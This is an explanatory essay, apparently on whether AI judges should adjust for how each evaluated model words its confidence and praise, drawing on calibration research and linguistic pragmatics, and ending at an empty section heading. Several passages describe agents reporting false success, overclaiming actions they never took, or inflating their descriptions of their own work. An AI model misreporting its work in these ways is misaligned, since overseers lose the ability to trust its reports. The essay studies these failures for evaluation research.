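# Should AI judges adjust for how each model uses words of confidence and praise?

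## What a judge does with another model's words

An AI judge is a language model that scores, compares or checks another model's work. Developers use judges to rank models, to decide whether a new version is ready for release, and to catch mistakes before one model builds on another's output. The model being judged, called the source, usually submits a description along with its work, and some models use words of confidence and praise more freely than others in these descriptions. The dispute is over whether the judge should correct for each model's habits.

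Suppose models A and B each repair the same fault in a payment program, and both repairs would pass the same tests, which the judge cannot run. Model A calls its repair "excellent". Model B calls its own "probably fine". The judge must score each repair from 1 to 10. Equal work deserves equal scores, so if A gets a 9 and B gets a 7 because of those remarks, B has lost two points for its wording. But the judge cannot confirm that the repairs are equal. It can only partly check the code, and the remarks come from models that had the chance to run it. A human reviewer who had worked with both programmers would probably consider their remarks, while remembering that one of them calls everything excellent.

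### How the words reach the judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name (LLM stands for large language model) and described its main forms. In single-answer grading, the judge reads one answer and assigns a score. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either form can include a reference solution for the judge to compare against. Single scores may miss small differences, while the number of pairs grows quickly, with ten models making 45 pairs. The two forms can also disagree. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4 and still not prefer the first when it sees them side by side. Pairwise comparison needs particular care when the answers are equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?*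 (2026) argues that a forced choice can overstate the evidence for a difference in quality, and with the repairs by A and B, the closing remarks may be the most visible difference left to influence the judge.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical judge prompt. It asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with one slot for the question and one for the response. Everything the model being judged wrote goes into the response slot, and the template doesn't separate the model's work from its remarks about that work.

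Some of this evaluative language (words that rate work or express confidence in it) appears inside the answer as epistemic markers, which are words and phrases that show how sure the speaker is. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which introduced a test set for judges called EMBER, divides these markers into strengtheners, such as "very confidently", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure". In one example, two answers try to name the first prime number above 50. One expresses uncertainty but correctly gives 53, while the other gives 51 "with a high degree of certainty", which is wrong because 51 is 3 times 17. A source may also state its confidence as a figure, such as "90% sure". When a model states its confidence in its output, in figures or in words, researchers call this verbalized confidence.

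An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor or a booking system. It typically ends by reporting that the task is done, for example that the bug is fixed and all tests pass. Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes showing the judge this final message as a common design choice. The message can be wrong, and Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that the state of the software contradicts.

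One model's review can also become another model's input. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, describe an upstream model that sends an answer and its supporting evidence to a downstream model, which must decide whether to trust the answer or spend effort verifying it. By then, the text may no longer show how uncertain the upstream model was. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) takes its title from this effect. A shaky decision reaches the next model in a finished form, such as a neatly filled-in data field, and looks as though someone had already checked it. The danger comes partly from missing words, because a bare answer can convey more confidence than its source had.

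### Grading work and weighing testimony

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of an agent's run from its outcome. A booking agent may finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. A judge can grade the work by checking the database. If it instead thinks a reservation is more likely because the agent wrote that sentence, it is treating the sentence as testimony.

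Philosophers disagree about when a listener may believe something on a speaker's say-so. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces the debate with a listener who hears last night's sports result either from a friend who is a highly reliable sports reporter or from a stranger. Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, say the listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons cannot rest on testimony. Local reductionists require reasons that concern this speaker on this occasion. Non-reductionists, whose view goes back to Thomas Reid, say the listener may believe what people say unless something counts against it.

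The debate is about human listeners, but local reductionism applies fairly directly to judges. To give weight to A's "excellent", a judge would need a record of how the work A called excellent had turned out. That record would have to come from tests or expert checks, since any further assurances from A would need a record of their own. A well-known objection also applies. A traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to the hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, even with no record of the stranger's reliability. A judge has no such record for a newly released model either, but still has to interpret its words.

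Most real assessments mix grading with testimony, because the judge can rarely check everything. Once the judge has found the reservation in the database, the agent's statement is no longer needed as evidence that the booking exists. When the judge can't check, as when it can't run tests on the two repairs, the source's words may be the best evidence left, or they may be uninformative.

Sometimes a judge needs to grade the model's statement itself. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as asserting, in a final response, an action or a level of completion that the evidence in the agent's own context contradicts, such as having read a file it never opened. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent or on whether the delivered work is correct. A judge could therefore give a sound repair full marks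 and the agent's report on it a low mark, a difference that a single score from 1 to 10 would hide.

### Quality, belief, words and score

The quality of the work, the source's belief about it, the source's words and the judge's score do not always match. The two repairs are equally good. Suppose each model puts the chance that its repair works at 85%. Then A and B differ only in their choice of words, and a judge that scores them 9 and 7 has treated a difference in style as a difference in merit. But if A puts the chance at 99% and B at 70%, both remarks report the models' beliefs accurately, and those beliefs differ. The judge receives the same two messages in both cases, so it cannot tell from the messages alone which case it is in.

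"Belief" here means a quantity that researchers estimate from a model's behavior. One method, described in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025), is to read the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer. Another is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the new responses contradict the original. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) uses this second method to compare the confidence a model expresses through uncertainty markers with how sure the model is.

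A reader of the output normally sees neither quantity. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) distinguishes the model's internal confidence from the confidence a reader forms from its language alone. In one toy example, the model gives its own answer a probability of 0.46, while a person who has read its explanation estimates 0.95. The readers in the paper are people, but a judge that receives only text has the same information.

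### Calibration, overconfidence and inflation

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a source says it is "90% sure" of each of 100 answers and 90 are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 points, and if 97 are correct, it is underconfident by 7. A source is calibrated overall only if the match holds at every level of confidence, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If the overconfident source gave another 100 answers at "60% sure" and got 60 right, its gaps would be 20 points and zero, and its expected calibration error would be 10 points.

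Good calibration does not make a source's statements informative. Steyvers and Peters distinguish calibration from sensitivity, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A source that says "70%" about every answer and gets 70 in 100 right is perfectly calibrated, but its statements don't help the judge find the 30 errors. Another source might say "99%" whenever it is right and "90%" whenever it is wrong. It is badly overconfident about its errors, but a judge that knew this habit could sort its answers perfectly. Knowing a source's habits lets a judge correct for a misleading scale, but it helps the judge find errors only if the source expresses different confidence in its right and wrong answers.

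Inflation is a source's habit of using stronger words or higher numbers than its results justify. Numbers can be checked directly, because claims made with "90%" confidence should come true nine times in ten. Words have no fixed percentage, so they must be compared with something, such as what other sources mean by the same word. If the repairs A calls "excellent" pass their tests 70% of the time, and the repairs most other models call "excellent" pass 95% of the time, A inflates the word. A might be overconfident, or it might only be using strong words for a modest belief. A judge that only wants to know whether the repair works can correct for the habit without knowing its cause.

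"Calibration" can also refer to adjusting the source, the judge, or the judge's reading of the source. Calibrating the source means changing it so that its stated confidence matches its results. Calibrating the judge means bringing its scores into line with a trusted standard, such as test results or expert grades; Anthropic notes that model-based graders need calibration against human graders to be accurate. Calibrating the judge's reading of the source changes only what the judge infers from the source's words, so that "90%" from a source that is right 70% of the time counts as 70%.

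A judge can do well against the general standard and still treat sources unequally. Suppose A and B each submit 50 faulty repairs, and the judge wrongly passes 8 of A's and 2 of B's. Its overall rate of false acceptance is 10 in 100, but it passes A's faulty repairs four times as often as B's. Li stresses that keeping the same judge throughout does not remove the problem, because its error rates can depend on which agent produced the work. The counts in this example don't show the reason for the difference, which could be A's confident wording or something in the code.

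### Three positions and four questions

One position is that the judge should use checked cases to estimate what "excellent" or "90% sure" has meant from each model, and interpret the words accordingly. Another is that the judge should ignore these words and not know which model wrote the work, so that only the work affects the score. The third is that developers should change how models use these words and numbers until they mean the same thing from every model.

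Few authors propose these approaches specifically for judges, but existing work illustrates each of them. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) starts from the observation that a model claiming 90% confidence may be less reliable than one claiming 70%. Its method corrects how a coordinator, a program that combines answers from several models, interprets each model's figures, without changing the models. The EMBER test set reflects the second view. Its markers do not change whether an answer is correct, so a sound judge should return the same verdict with or without them. Fan and colleagues train the models to attach a calibrated probability to what they pass on. The approaches can be combined in part, but learning and hiding conflict. A judge that does not know which model wrote an answer cannot apply a correction estimated separately for each model, so another part of the system would have to apply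 it.

Much of the disagreement depends on two facts: how much sources differ, and whether each source's usage is stable. If every model overstated its work by the same amount, one correction would work for all of them, and a judge would not need a separate record for each. Liu and Cohan point out that a model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently, in which case a reader could learn what the model means by it. If the meaning shifts with the subject, a record from last month's tasks is of little use. Armstrong notes that a correction can go out of date when the tasks change, even if the models stay the same.

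People adjust to a speaker who has a low threshold for calling something "good". Testing can show whether a language model acting as a judge can do the same when someone tells it about a source's habits or shows it past cases. If it can't, the correction has to be calculated outside the judge.

The judge's own scale may also shift. Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. If A's average falls from 8 to 7 after such a change, A may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. To tell these apart, an evaluator can have the judge repeatedly score an anchor set, a fixed set of items of known quality. A shift in those scores reveals judge drift, a change over time in how the judge's scores relate to the intended standard. Steady scores don't guarantee that the judge scores new models correctly because,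 as Li explains, fixed items cannot reveal an error that only a new model's output triggers.

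## The case for learning each model's way of speaking

The argument for learning comes from pragmatics, the study of how context determines what speakers mean. Words like "good" and "probably" have no agreed cut-off, so two people can use them differently without either making a mistake, and a listener who knows how each person talks learns more from the same sentence. Linguists developed this argument for people, but applied to AI judges, it implies that model A's "excellent" and model B's "probably fine" may describe equally good repairs, and that a judge needs information about how each model uses those words to compare the repairs.

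### Words with a movable threshold

"Long", "heavy" and "good" are gradable adjectives, which place things on a scale. On the account that the linguist Christopher Kennedy and others developed, "this pole is long" is true if the pole's length reaches a threshold, but the sentence does not specify that threshold. *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* (Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a two-metre pole, which counts as long beside shorter poles but not beside longer ones. A shopper looking at poles from one to three metres, in steps of a centimetre, will call some long and others not long, but will hesitate over those in the middle even if they know each pole's exact length.

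Kennedy distinguishes these relative adjectives from absolute ones such as "empty" and "straight", whose scales have an end point. One test is whether the adjective can follow "completely": a theatre can be completely empty, but a pole can't be completely long. The threshold for an absolute adjective is usually the end of the scale, so speakers have less room to differ. Judges will see both kinds of language in their sources. "Good" behaves like "long", while "all tests pass" has an end point. A source that writes "all tests pass" when two tests fail has made a false statement, and it would be odd to excuse this as a lax threshold. People do sometimes use absolute terms loosely. A theatre owner may call a nearly empty house "empty" when complaining to the band's manager, but not when a detective asks whether a suspect was in the audience.

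Words of confidence fit the same scheme. In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen (2020) treat "it will probably rain" as true when the probability of rain exceeds the speaker's threshold for "probably". Fitting this model to people's judgments, they found likely thresholds for "might" just above zero, and likely thresholds for "probably" mostly above 50% but spread over a wide range. This spread makes it hard for a listener to know which threshold a speaker is using.

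### Inferring the quality and the threshold together

A listener who hears "good" faces two unknowns, the quality of the thing and the threshold of the speaker. Lassiter and Goodman (2017), in *Adjectival vagueness in a Bayesian model of interpretation*, describe a listener who infers both at once. The listener starts with probabilities for each possible quality and threshold, and raises those that make the speaker's choice of words more likely:

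P(quality, threshold | "good") ∝ P("good" | quality, threshold) × P(quality) × P(threshold)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The first term on the right describes the speaker, who either says "good" or says nothing. The probability of saying it grows with how much it would tell a literal-minded listener, one who knows the threshold and rules out everything below it, and shrinks with the effort of speaking:

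P("good" | quality, threshold) ∝ exp(λ × (log P(quality | quality ≥ threshold) − cost))

The number λ sets how reliably the speaker picks the more useful option. Because the speaker tends to pick that option, a listener can learn something from "long" without knowing the threshold in advance. The word would convey too little information to be worth using if three quarters of all poles counted as long, and it would seldom be true if only one in a hundred did. The listener therefore settles on thresholds somewhat above the average length and concludes that the pole is well above it.

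A judge can estimate quality more accurately if it knows how the speaker uses words of praise. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, with all five levels equally likely, and a judge hears only whether the speaker calls a work "good". For simplicity, assume a strict speaker calls every work at level 4 or above "good", and a lax speaker every work at level 2 or above. Works the strict speaker calls "good" average 4.5, and those the lax speaker calls "good" average 3.5. If the judge doesn't know which speaker it is hearing, and either is equally likely, the average given the word "good" is 3.83. This is closer to the lax speaker's average because the lax speaker says "good" four times in five and the strict speaker only two in five, so there is a 2 in 3 chance that a speaker who says "good" is the lax one.

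| Speaker | Average quality after "good" | Average quality without "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (from 4 up) | 4.5 | 2 |
| Lax (from 2 up) | 3.5 | 1 |
| Equally likely to be either | 3.83 | 1.75 |
| Calls everything "good" | 3 | never occurs |

Silence from the lax speaker is worth more than praise. It means that the work is a 1.

The example also shows roughly how much each kind of ignorance adds to a judge's error. A judge that ignores the word guesses 3 every time, and its average squared error is 2. If it reads the word as coming from an unknown speaker, the error falls to 0.96. If it knows which speaker it has, the error is 0.75, averaged over the two. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using the word at all, and knowing the speaker adds a smaller amount. But a judge that doesn't know the speaker treats the two sources unfairly, because the shared reading of 3.83 overrates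 the lax speaker's "good" work by a third of a point and underrates the strict speaker's by two thirds.

A listener can learn how strict a speaker is from repeated praise. A lax speaker calls three works in a row "good" with probability (4/5)³, and a strict one with probability (2/5)³. The first is eight times the second, so if the speaker was equally likely to be lax or strict at the start, the chance of a lax speaker is now 8 in 9. This assumes that speakers say "good" whenever it applies. In the full model, with λ at 1 and no cost, a strict speaker has more reason to use the word because it is more informative under a strict standard. The strict speaker then says "good" in 5 of 7 cases where it applies, and the lax one in 5 of 9. Three "good"s still point to a lax speaker, but with a probability of 79% instead of 89%.

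Xiang and colleagues tested how well the Lassiter and Goodman model describes real listeners, using pictures of objects in five sizes or degrees. One group of 97 people chose the most likely object in each set, which supplied the model's starting probabilities. Another 116 marked the objects that a sentence such as "It is tall" described, and 135 read a sentence such as "It was tall" and guessed which object the speaker had seen. The model accounted for 78% of the variation in the guesses, but only 60% of the variation in judgments of which objects the sentence described. Its main weakness was with adjectives such as "full", which people reserved for the end of the scale more strictly than the model predicted.

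The guesses matter more for a judge, which has to estimate how good the work is, and the model does well on them. But for relative adjectives alone, the kind that "good" resembles, the order reversed, with 69% for the guesses and 82% for the truth judgments. The starting probabilities also depended on how the researchers asked for them, and a second method that used sliders produced nearly flat ones. The experiment also did not vary the speaker.

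### Experiments on learning a speaker

Schuster and Degen first asked 420 people what they expected an adult to say when a child asks for a blue gumball from a machine. The machine is too high for the child to see into, but the adult can see the gumballs. When 60% of them were blue, expectations were split between "You might get a blue one" and "You'll probably get a blue one". People also disagreed with each other. One person expected "probably" only when more than 75% were blue, while another expected it as soon as the share passed 50%.

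The next experiment therefore focused on 60%. In it, 80 people each watched 20 short scenes with one speaker, either a "cautious" one who said "might" at 60% or a "confident" one who said "probably". The participants then predicted what the same speaker would say about other machines by dividing 100 points among "might", "probably" and something else. Those who had watched the confident speaker expected "probably" over a wider range of machines. The difference between the groups was about five times its standard error (t = 4.98). Participants might only have learned which word their speaker used more often, so Schuster and Degen repeated the experiment with 80 new people and equal numbers of "might" and "probably". The difference shrank but remained (t = 2.99).

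The third experiment comes closest to what a judge would have to do, because listeners had to use habits they had learned from cases they could check to interpret statements they couldn't. Another 80 people watched one of the speakers, heard new statements without seeing the machine, and spread ten coins over nine possible machines to show which the speaker had probably seen. They inferred a higher share of blue gumballs from the same word when the cautious speaker said it (t = 5.84 for "might" and 3.92 for "probably").

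Listeners learned a speaker's preferences among words as well as the speaker's thresholds. If a speaker uses "probably" from 75% and "almost certainly" from 95%, "probably" suggests something between 75% and 95%, since otherwise the speaker could have used the stronger phrase. If another speaker has the same thresholds but dislikes saying "almost certainly", "probably" can mean anything from 75% to 100%. When Schuster and Degen compared versions of their model, the version in which listeners updated both thresholds and preferences had the best overall fit. By the same logic, a judge would need to know which words a source avoids. If model B never writes "excellent", it has to use phrases like "probably fine" for its excellent work too.

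The finding extends to "some" and "many". Schuster and Degen build on a 2016 study by Yildirim, Degen, Tanenhaus and Jaeger, in which two speakers described bowls holding about equal numbers of green and blue candies. One speaker said "some of the candies are green" and the other said "many". Listeners came to expect different wording from each, though the effect was considerably smaller than when each listener heard only one speaker.

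*Threshold adaptation and its time course*, by Xiang, Kennedy and Kramer, reports a test of the adjectives "tall", "bent" and "plain" on 120 people in four groups. Each person heard a statement about a picture 24 times. Hearing "this is tall" about a borderline candle made people readier to call candles tall, and "this is not tall" made them less ready. The shift appeared by the second repetition and did not grow afterwards. It was less consistent for the absolute adjectives "bent" and "plain". Oddly, people who heard "this is tall" about the tallest candle, a clear case, became stricter about using the word. The full Lassiter and Goodman model predicts some movement in this direction, because a strict speaker has more reason to use the word. The checked cases in a source's record could mislead a judge in the same way, since a list of obvious successes that the source called "good" could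 make the source look stricter than it is.

Listeners can also ask speakers what they mean. In *Semantic Adaptation to the Interpretation of Gradable Adjectives via Active Linguistic Interaction* (Pezzelle and Fernández, 2023), participants had to work out how a partner used "big" and "small", and could ask clarification questions. They asked when in doubt, despite the effort, and then understood the partner better. Their questions also improved as the exchange went on. A judge could ask a source what it means by "fine", although the answer would be another statement by the same source.

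All of these set-ups leave room for another explanation. A listener who hears "probably" at 60% might think the speaker has misjudged the gumballs, rather than that the speaker uses the word differently. Cao and Schuster (2025) tried to rule this out in *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions* by moving the scene to an airport queue, where a sign gives the waiting time in minutes, so the speaker has nothing to estimate. After hearing a speaker call 30 minutes either "a bit" or "a while", 60 participants shifted their expectations much as in the gumball studies (t = 3.48). This suggests that people do learn what a speaker means by a word, although the average waiting time also differed between the two groups, and Cao and Schuster accept that this could have contributed. When a source reports on its own code, there is no equivalent of the airport sign to rule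 out misjudgment. The difference matters when the work changes, because a source may stop misjudging its work on easier tasks but will still use words in the same way.

Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus (2016), in *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences*, found that people also extended what they had learned about a speaker's use of one pair of adjectives to new adjectives. This makes the learning approach more practical, since no record will contain every phrase a source might use. However, Wu and Cai (2026), reviewing this literature in *A model of rational interlocutors*, note that listeners generalized from a speaker who left out needed adjectives, but not in the same way from one who added needless ones.

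### Two speakers at once

A judge usually compares several sources, so the experiments with two speakers are the closer parallel, but their results are less encouraging. In *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* (2019), Schuster and Degen had each participant watch 20 scenes of the cautious speaker and 20 of the confident one, then predict what each would say. The 72 participants (out of 104) who passed the attention checks did distinguish the speakers, by 0.486 standard deviations (Cohen's d), compared with 1.263 in the earlier experiment with one speaker per listener.

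Part of the drop came from the testing itself, because answers about one speaker influenced later answers about the other. In the first block of answers alone, the effect was higher, at 0.723, but still well short of 1.263. Listeners may have confused the speakers in memory, or they may have been learning both how each speaker talks and how people talk in this situation. A scripting error helped separate these explanations. It gave one set of participants two speakers of the same type, and the effect grew to 1.68. Confusion alone would not explain that increase, since mixing up two speakers who talk the same way does no harm. If people also learn about the situation, two similar speakers would strengthen the effect, while two opposite ones would pull the listener's expectations towards an average. Schuster and Degen favour this explanation but say it is premature to be certain. The accidental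 version also contained a few extra scenes, which they think are unlikely to explain the increase.

*Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions* (Schuster, Mayn and Demberg, 2023) reanalyzes the two-speaker data, scoring each participant separately. Most participants had similar expectations of both speakers. A smaller group had learned how each speaker used the expressions, and this group produced much of the difference that the 2019 paper reported for listeners in general.

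To find what set that group apart, they also tested participants' working memory, ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes, ability to resist a tempting wrong answer, and exposure to books. Only the memory test, in which people follow several categories in a stream of words and recall the latest word in each, predicted who would adapt. The link appeared among 95 people and again in a planned repeat with 91. In both experiments, listeners also leaned towards whichever speaker they had heard last. So keeping track of how each speaker talks seems to depend a good deal on working memory, and less than one might expect on insight into other minds. A judge could keep a written record for each source instead of relying on memory, provided that it then used the record.

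### Praise from a kind speaker

The speakers discussed so far have only wanted to inform, but people also speak to be kind, as when they praise a dull talk in front of the lecturer. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) models a speaker who wants to convey information, be kind and look good. The weight given to each aim determines how likely the speaker is to choose each remark. The model closely predicted people's choices of words in socially delicate situations, and did better with all three aims than with only some of them.

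A kind speaker's "good" is therefore less informative than an honest one's. If the honest speaker is the strict one from the example above, their "good" means 4.5 on average. The kind speaker says "good" of every 4 and 5 too, but also of half the weaker works, to spare people's feelings, so their "good" means 3.43 on average. That is close to the lax speaker's 3.5, but the kind speaker sometimes says "good" of a 1, which the lax speaker never does.

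Kindness also depends on the audience, so a threshold estimated in one setting may fail in another. The same reviewer can be generous to the author's face and blunt in a private note to the editor. Similarly, a judge that learned A's usage from upbeat messages to customers might misread A's terser reports to another program. A model describing its own work is more like a speaker who wants to look good than one who wants to be kind, but only in the sense that its reports may be rosier than its results for reasons unrelated to what it takes the words to mean. Schuster and Degen suggest that listeners might "explain away" the confidence of a speaker who has an incentive to encourage, but they leave the question to future research.

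### From human listeners to AI judges

While learning, participants in these experiments saw the gumballs, the candle or the sign and heard the word that went with it. A judge often sees only the word and part of the work. This is the largest gap between the experiments and a judge's work, and it matters because words alone can't distinguish a lax source from a capable one. Égré (2021), in *Comments on "Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention"*, notes that the models can allow the speaker and listener to have the same expectations about the thing described. The calculation in which three "good"s pointed to a lax speaker relied on a similar assumption, that every speaker's work was equally likely to be a 1 or a 5.

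Without that assumption, the conclusion can flip. Suppose the source either is lax and produces ordinary work, as before, or is strict and produces work that is always a 4 or a 5. The strict source calls three works in a row "good" every time, while the lax one does so about half the time. If the two were equally likely at the start, three ratings of "good" make the strict source about twice as likely as the lax one. A judge that inferred laxness from the praise alone would mark down its best source.

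Checked cases solve this if the work's true quality lies between the possible thresholds, which is why the gumball experiments centred on 60%. If a work that the source called "good" turns out to be a 3, the source is not strict. If it turns out to be a 5, both kinds of speaker would have called it good, so in the simple version of the example the case doesn't help the judge locate the threshold. The true quality also has to come from outside the judge. If the judge uses its own scores, and those scores already rose when it read "excellent", the record will confirm the error it was meant to correct.

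A judge may also treat different models too much like an average speaker. If it read A and B together and behaved like the 2019 participants, it would correct too little for each, leaving A somewhat overrated and B somewhat underrated. Some pull towards the average is reasonable when the record is short, since a judge can learn little about a source from a few cases, but the pull should weaken as the record grows.

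A speaker's threshold for using a word may also depend on the topic. Wang, Anderson and Prasad (2025), in *To know what you might say, I will probably need to know*, had the same people describe gumball machines and election forecasts, and analysed the answers of 85 of them. They preferred "might" at probabilities from 30% to 60% for gumballs, but only at 50% for elections. They may have adjusted the election forecast for how far they trusted it before choosing a word. If models are similar, knowing what B means by "probably" on payment code may be little help in interpreting B's "probably" on a legal question.

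The human evidence shows that people can learn how a speaker uses words, often from a handful of examples, but many don't manage it with two speakers. The case for a judge that learns each model's usage rests more on a statistical argument than on this evidence. If models use "good" differently and the judge has reliable records of each one's usage, interpreting each model by its own record gives better estimates on average than interpreting them all the same way.

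Defenders of learning can also use the arithmetic to reply to those who want the judge to ignore such words altogether. In the example, a speaker who calls everything "good" leaves the estimate at its starting value of 3, so a judge that has learned this habit gives the word no weight. Human listeners do something comparable. Wu and Cai describe an eye-tracking experiment by Grodner and Sedivy in which people who heard "pick up the tall cup" normally looked sooner at the tall cup if a short one stood nearby, because the adjective suggested a contrast. Other listeners showed no sign of this when the experimenters had described the speaker as impaired and the speaker kept mislabelling things. They apparently did not take that speaker's choice of words as evidence.

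## How a correction for each source is calculated

A judge can weigh a source's words correctly if it knows how often the source uses them on correct answers and how often on wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines these two rates with the share of answers that are correct to begin with:

P(correct | words) = P(words | correct) × P(correct) / P(words)

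P(words) is the share of all the source's answers that contain the words. Suppose models A and B are each correct on 60% of their answers. Model A uses "I am confident" in 90% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, while model B uses it in 50% and 5%. In 100 answers, A uses the phrase 78 times, and 54 of those answers are correct, so an answer from A that contains the phrase has a 69% chance of being correct. B uses it 32 times, and 30 of those answers are correct, so the chance for B is 94%.

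The absence of "I am confident" is also evidence. A leaves the phrase out of 22 answers, of which 6 are correct (27%). B leaves it out of 68, of which 30 are correct (44%). Its absence is therefore a stronger sign that an answer is wrong when the answer comes from A.

| Source | Chance of being correct with the phrase | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 27% |
| B | 94% | 44% |
| A and B read alike | 76% | 40% |

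The last row shows the result of merging the two models' records. A judge that applied it to both models would overrate A's confident answers by 7 points and underrate B's by 17.

The rule is easier to use with odds. When 60% of answers are correct, the odds that an answer is correct are 1.5 to 1. The phrase multiplies those odds by 90/60, or 1.5, when A uses it and by 50/5, or 10, when B does. This multiplier, the likelihood ratio, is more useful to record than the 69% or the 94%, because those figures change with the difficulty of the work. If only 30% of answers were correct, the phrase would imply a 39% chance that A's answer was correct and an 81% chance that B's was, provided both models kept using it at the same rates on harder tasks.

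A judge that has read the code can start from its own estimate instead. If it puts the chance that a repair works at 80%, A's phrase raises that to 86% and B's to 98%. This assumes the words add information that the judge didn't get from the code. If A uses "I am confident" whenever its code looks tidy, and the judge has already raised its estimate because the code is tidy, the judge will count the same evidence twice.

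### Why the calculation needs checked cases

A judge can count how often A uses the phrase "I am confident" without checking any answers. The result, 78%, depends on three unknown rates: how often A is correct, how often it uses the phrase when it is correct, and how often it uses the phrase when it is wrong. Many combinations of these rates produce 78%, so the judge needs checked answers to find out which one applies. For example, suppose a third model, C, is correct 80% of the time and uses the phrase on 95% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. C also uses the phrase in 78 of every 100 answers, but 76 of those 78 are correct, or 97%.

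The number of checks need not be huge. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), which corrected confidence scores on mathematical questions, found that 50 checked examples already improved calibration substantially, although the corrections carried over unevenly to other datasets and models. Those scores were computed from the probabilities that models assign to their output, and every answer had one. Phrases can be harder to correct for, because the most informative cases may be rare. Among 50 of B's answers, about 20 will be wrong, and the phrase "I am confident" appears in only one in twenty of B's wrong answers. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 contains the phrase, in which case its estimated rate among wrong answers would be zero, and applying Bayes' rule would make any answer from B that contains it seem certain to be correct.

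### Pooling information across sources

Statisticians avoid such extreme estimates by pooling, which means combining a source's own record with the average for other sources. A simple version treats the average as if it were a number of extra checked cases, w:

pooled rate = (wrong answers with the phrase + w × average rate) / (wrong answers checked + w)

Suppose that other models use the phrase on an average of 30% of their wrong answers, and that w is 5. B used it on 0 of 20 wrong answers, so its estimated rate is (0 + 5 × 0.3) / (20 + 5), or 6%. If the judge's estimate of B's rate on correct answers is accurate, it now takes "I am confident" from B to mean a 93% chance of being correct, close to the true 94%. A new model with no checked errors starts at the 30% average. For a model with 200 checked errors, 10 of them with the phrase, the estimate is 5.6%, and the average barely affects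 it.

The right value of w depends on how much sources differ. It equals p(1 − p)/v − 1, where p is the average rate and v is the variance of the true rates between sources. A value of 5 suits sources whose true rates have a standard deviation of about 19 points. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, w would be 83, the same record would give B a rate of 24%, and its "I am confident" would mean 76%. Setting w to zero gives each source a separate correction, while an extremely large w gives them all a single shared one. A judge doesn't have to choose between these in advance, but it does need checked cases from enough sources to estimate how much they differ.

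Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compared shared and separate corrections. Eleven small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered school science questions and questions designed to attract common misconceptions, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The average calibration error was 15.7 points with one correction for everything, 15.5 with one for each task, and 7.2 with one for each model on each task. Shen's conclusion that knowing the model halves the error slightly overstates the result, because the best correction was based on both the model and the task, and Shen did not report one based only on the model. The comparison also left out 8 of the 22 combinations of model and task because this type of correction could not handle them.

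These models hardly differed in how they expressed confidence. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% in every combination, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. The separate corrections therefore mostly adjusted for differences in ability. They can still help a judge assess whether an answer is right, but they are weak evidence that models have different thresholds for using the same words.

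### Translating one speaker's words into another's

Psychologists have tried a simpler approach with people, matching one person's phrases to another's without checking whether anyone was right. In *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"*, Karelitz and Budescu (2004) had participants judge the probabilities of the same events in numbers and in words. The researchers then converted each forecaster's phrases into the recipient's phrases and measured how well the two sets agreed. Conversion significantly reduced communication errors in every case they studied.

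One way to convert phrases is by rank. In an experiment at the University of Maryland, 29 students each chose seven phrases that they would normally use and ordered them from least to most probable. They chose 102 different phrases, 64 of which appeared on only one list. "Almost certain" ranked anywhere from third to sixth. The students then used their own phrases to describe 100 spinners with different shares of red and 100 possible future events. Their descriptions showed what range of probabilities each phrase covered.

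The distance between two students' phrases is 0 if they cover the same probabilities in the same proportions and 1 if they don't overlap. In the spinner task, phrases with the same rank were 0.30 to 0.49 apart on average, while phrases one rank apart were 0.73 to 0.88 apart. So the fifth phrase on one student's list is a fair translation of the fifth on another's, even if the words are different. The pattern was the same but weaker for future events.

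The students' lists may have lined up partly because the instructions encouraged them to pick phrases for 0%, 50% and 100% first. Models' vocabularies might not cover the same range. If A's phrases for its own work run only from "good" to "flawless", its lowest phrase is a poor match for B's "probably broken". Translation also reveals only what a speaker means. It could show that A's "excellent" and B's "almost certain" both mean 95%, but if the repairs A calls "excellent" work only 70% of the time, the judge needs checked cases to find that out.

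### Errors in the judge that depend on the source

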